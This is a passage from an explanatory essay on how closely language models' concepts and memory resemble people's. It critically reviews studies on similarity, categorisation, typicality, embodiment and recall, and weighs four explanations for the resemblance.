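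Some of the same researchers later compared 77 newer open models with people on 128 objects (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*). The models' only task was to choose the more similar item, so the results show how well newer models match people but not whether the models' concepts stay the same across tasks.

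In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) measured a different kind of gap, between how models and people group items. They collected ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic experiments, including some of Rosch's. They then sorted the vectors from more than 40 models into as many groups as there were human categories, and compared the two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layer. A version of BERT with 340 million parameters scored 0.60, as high as some models a hundred times its size.

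In one model, OLMo 7B, agreement with the human categories reached about 80 per cent of its final level in the first tenth of training. This fits Saxe's networks, which learn broad distinctions first.

Models agreed with people much less within categories. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird". They mainly used the vectors that a model starts from, before any layer has added to them. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The correlation was even weaker in the later layers that separated the categories best.

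However, typicality can be missing from a model's vectors and still show up in its neurons or answers. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that neurons matched people's typicality judgments far better than vectors from the same models did, and Misra and others found typicality effects in models' answers. The correlations in Shani's study are therefore good evidence about where "robin" sits relative to "bird" in a model's vectors, but weaker evidence about what the model treats as typical when it answers a question.

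Shani and colleagues also measured how efficiently people and models group things, with a formula that has two costs:

*L* = *I* + β*D*

*I* = log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n* log₂ *n*

Here *I* is the complexity of the grouping in bits, *N* is the total number of items, *n* is the number of items in a group, and the sum runs over the groups. *I* rises as the groups get smaller. The distortion, *D*, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. β sets how much distortion counts. A low *L* means a few compact groups describe the items well.

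For a small example, imagine a model that places four animals along a line, with the sparrow at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 5 and the seal at 6. With β set to 1:

| Grouping | *I* | *D* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (sparrow, penguin) and mammals (bat, seal) | 1 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| Fliers (sparrow, bat) and swimmers (penguin, seal) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

In the real data, the models' groups always had a lower *L* than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress knowledge aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve detail and allow flexible reasoning.

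The method largely guarantees this result. The researchers formed the models' groups with *k*-means, which searches for groups with the lowest possible distortion, and distortion is half of the formula. Nobody chose the human categories to fit a model's vectors. The old experiments supplied ratings but no vectors, so the distances for the human categories presumably also come from the models. In the example, the second grouping gets the better score because it fits the model's own line, and it would do so however people store what they know about bats. The study is therefore weak evidence that models compress more than people do.

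The most negative result on how close models are to people comes from Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*. They built three networks each for people, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: one from free associations, one from definitions, and one from category relations such as "a cardiologist is a kind of doctor". They then tested whether they could merge any of the three without losing much information about which words connect. They could merge the association and category networks for both models, but had to keep all three separate for people.

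This seems to support the claim directly, because it suggests that a model's knowledge of categories is largely association. The researchers noticed that models often filled in an associated word where no proper answer existed. When asked for the opposite of "chair", for example, a model was likely to give "table", although "chair" has no opposite.

The comparison is unfair to the models, though. The human definitions and category relations came from WordNet, a reference work, rather than from participants. Its compilers had time to check their entries and could leave blanks. Someone pressed for the opposite of "chair" might well say "table" too. But the models' filling in of blanks doesn't explain the whole result. Llama's category network averaged 8 links per word, close to WordNet's 6, and still merged with Llama's associations.

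The team also measured gender stereotypes in each network. In the human data, these were strongest in the associations and weaker in the definitions and category relations, whether the words concerned jobs, traits, home and career, or art and science. In the models, they varied by topic with no clear pattern. Abramski and her co-authors conclude that the models' representations are "of a completely different nature" from people's. But a dictionary definition of "nurse" need not mention women, even if its writer thinks of nurses as women, so the low bias in the human definitions is poor evidence about what people store. A fairer test would ask ordinary people for quick definitions and opposites, with the same instructions as the models.

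### What words leave out

All these studies compare how concepts relate to one another. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argued that this misses much of what people know about words, because people also connect words to what they see, want and believe. Someone who needs to open a bottle of wine knows a corkscrew would help, can recognise one in a drawer, and might try a screw and pliers if there isn't one. A model trained only to predict words learns how "corkscrew" relates to other words but, in their view, not how it relates to perception, goals and beliefs.

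A similarity table can't settle this argument, because a model could put "corkscrew" next to "bottle opener", as people do, and have none of those other links.

The argument predicts where models should fall short, and some evidence supports it. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 concepts. Both models agreed well with people on matters such as emotion, but less well on what things look or feel like and how people use their bodies with them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the study links to GPT-4's training on images.

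Studdiford and colleagues, however, found that models trained on images matched people no better than text-only models did, and slightly worse once the researchers accounted for other differences. But they had few image-trained models, and their set of 128 objects didn't test the senses separately. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides being trained on images. Models trained on text fairly clearly lag behind people on sensory knowledge, but it is much less clear how much training on images helps.

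Lake and Murphy were also writing about models that only predicted text. Developers now also train models to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This gives a model some connection between words and goals, but those goals are very different from a bodily need such as thirst.

### Four explanations

Models partly resemble people, most clearly in how they group things into broad categories. There are four main explanations for this, and each makes a prediction that the others don't.

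| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The tests mostly measure what any learner would get right | Very simple systems do well too, and the match weakens on finer distinctions |
| Later training favours answers that sound human | A chat model matches people better than the model its developers started from |
| Models copy the resemblance from human text | A model trained on text without people's habits does not show them |
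| Similar learning from similar statistics leads to similar structure | Networks that never see human writing resemble people too |

More than one may be true, and different resemblances may have different causes.

### Easy tests

Simple systems do very well on some of these tests. In the study by Studdiford and colleagues, FastText, an older method similar to word2vec, matched people notably well for a system so much smaller than the language models. In Shani's study, word2vec and GloVe agreed with human categories about as well as recent models did. Marco Baroni and colleagues reported in 2014 that simple word vectors could reach a correlation of 0.80 on the word pairs that Fedzechkina's team later used, which is as good as the neurons in the largest Pythia model.

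More capable models don't always match people more closely. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched people less closely than some open models that scored much lower on a standard reasoning test.

A model can score high just by separating broad categories. In the study of reptiles and tools, the 30 items make 435 pairs, 225 of which put a reptile with a tool. Suppose people rate pairs from the same group at about 0.7 and mixed pairs at about 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each case. A program that gave every same-group pair a 1 and every mixed pair a 0 would have a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings, without any information about how a gecko differs from a crocodile.

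Models also match people less closely on finer distinctions, as this explanation predicts. They separate furniture from birds more reliably than they rank birds by typicality. Studdiford and colleagues found that models agreed with people more about typical members of a category than about unusual ones, so a test of mostly familiar, typical objects will make models look more human than they are.

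The tests also leave out part of human memory. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, people have a separate store for single events, and questions about robins and hammers would not reveal that a model lacks one.

Easy tests therefore explain much of the agreement between models and people on broad categories, but not the results that simple word vectors could not produce, such as models' judgements about whether someone could clean a cloud or stay awake for five days.

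### Training to sound human

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further on examples of good answers, a step called instruction tuning, and on people's preferences between answers. If this later training makes models resemble people, base models should resemble people less than the further-trained models do.

In Studdiford's comparison, instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of how closely a model matched people, ahead of the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. For a few models, the researchers also compared versions from different stages of training. Training on example answers and training on preferences both improved the match. Training that rewards a model only for verifiably correct answers had less effect, which makes sense if the improvement comes from imitating or pleasing people.

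However, the test favours tuned models. Each model had to answer questions such as whether a lion is more like a car or a banjo, replying with only the name of an item. A base model might store the relevant knowledge and still continue the text in some other way. Models that were better at following instructions in general also matched people better, with a correlation of 0.68. Researchers could separate knowledge from instruction-following by comparing the similarities between a model's vectors before and after tuning, without asking it any questions. The study's comparison of tuned and untuned models is also correlational, as Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge, because the models can differ in other ways.

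Later training can't be the main cause, because the Pythia models are base models and the overlap between their neurons still came close to the level of agreement between people.

### Human habits in human text

A model could learn to resemble people just from text about how people think. Many textbooks describe Rosch's experiments, so a model's training data may include the finding that a robin is a typical bird and a penguin isn't. Tests with invented words, such as "daxable", avoid this problem. A model could also pick up the resemblance from ordinary writing, which may reflect how people remember things even when it isn't about memory.

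Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, argues for this second possibility. He gave GPT-J lists of up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by some unrelated text and then an unfinished sentence about Paul. The model recalled facts at the beginning and end of the list most easily, as people do. Recall also improved when Janik added detail to a fact, for example that the guitar was electric and Paul played it in a local garage band, even though the unfinished sentence didn't mention that detail. Repeating the list after a gap helped more than repeating it straight away.

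GPT-J also forgot in a way that resembles human forgetting. Janik inserted either many repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" or ten new facts before the question. New facts about the same people, such as "Paul is a physicist", reduced recall far more than the repetitions did, even though they contradicted nothing in the list. Anderson's participants had a similar problem when they learned several facts about one lawyer.

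Janik thinks most of these effects are more likely to come from the training text than from the design of the transformer. A transformer can read the whole list at once when it answers, so earlier facts don't fade with time as they might for a person. The way it encodes position, which makes nearby words more alike, doesn't seem to explain better recall of the last facts, because the smallest Pythia model encodes position in the same way and didn't recall them better. GPT-J's recall also rose at first as Janik put more text between the list and the question, whereas a built-in preference for nearby words would have made it fall. He thinks interference, however, may well come from the design, since attention works by matching similar items and two facts about Paul are similar.

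The experiment is good evidence that GPT-J learned some of these patterns in training, but weaker evidence that they came from human memory. The end of a passage usually matters most for predicting what follows, so a model might learn to favour recent facts from any text that stays on one subject for a while, whether or not a person wrote it. A very small model might also perform too poorly overall to show an effect that comes from its design. Janik tested only transformers and did not vary the training text. He also put the facts in the prompt, as in the tests of the fan effect, so the results are weak evidence about what a model stores in its weights.

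The training text determines which associations a model has. Talkie, trained on writing from before 1931, answers like a person of that time, and the gender that OLMo 2 associates with a job follows its training text. But both remaining explanations predict this, so it doesn't favor either one. Even a learner that resembled people for reasons unrelated to its training text would learn different stereotypes from different books.

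### Similar learning

If the resemblance to people comes from learning itself, networks should show it even when trained without human writing. Hinton and Saxe trained networks on tables of facts, with no text. Saxe's networks learned broad distinctions before fine ones, and Hinton's grouped people by generation. The tables were small and tidy, though, and the researchers had built the categories into them.

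The resemblance to people is harder to explain in networks that learn from photographs. Studdiford and colleagues cite work by Talia Konkle and George Alvarez, whose networks learned without labels or captions by working out which images were altered copies of the same picture. Activity in these networks came to resemble activity in the parts of the human brain that handle vision. A network can therefore become more like people without learning from anything they have written. The photographs still reflect human choices, though, because people took them and usually put something they care about in the middle.

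In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader proposal, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested that as networks improve, they converge on the same representation of the world, whatever data they learn from. To test this, they gave pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether items that were close neighbours for one network were also close neighbours for the other. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision networks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* makes a related case for shared structure, with evidence ranging from children's concepts to the perception of smells.

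The trend in Huh's results is more impressive than the amount of agreement. The highest score was about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment. Critics can also object that the two kinds of data are not independent, since people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. Two networks could agree because both learned from data shaped by human interests, and then we couldn't tell from their agreement whether they were learning or copying.

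A cleaner test uses data that doesn't reflect anyone's interests. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on overshadowing come close, because some used random tokens, and common sequences still displaced rare ones. No human author had put that tendency into the data, so learning from uneven statistics is enough to produce this kind of mistake. Real text supplies the particular pairing, such as North Korea with Kim Jong Un.

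The same approach could test Janik's argument. A program could generate millions of plain reports about an invented world of people, animals and towns, with the facts in random order and no extra emphasis on the first or last. If a model trained on those reports still recalled the beginning and end of a list best, human writing could not be the reason.
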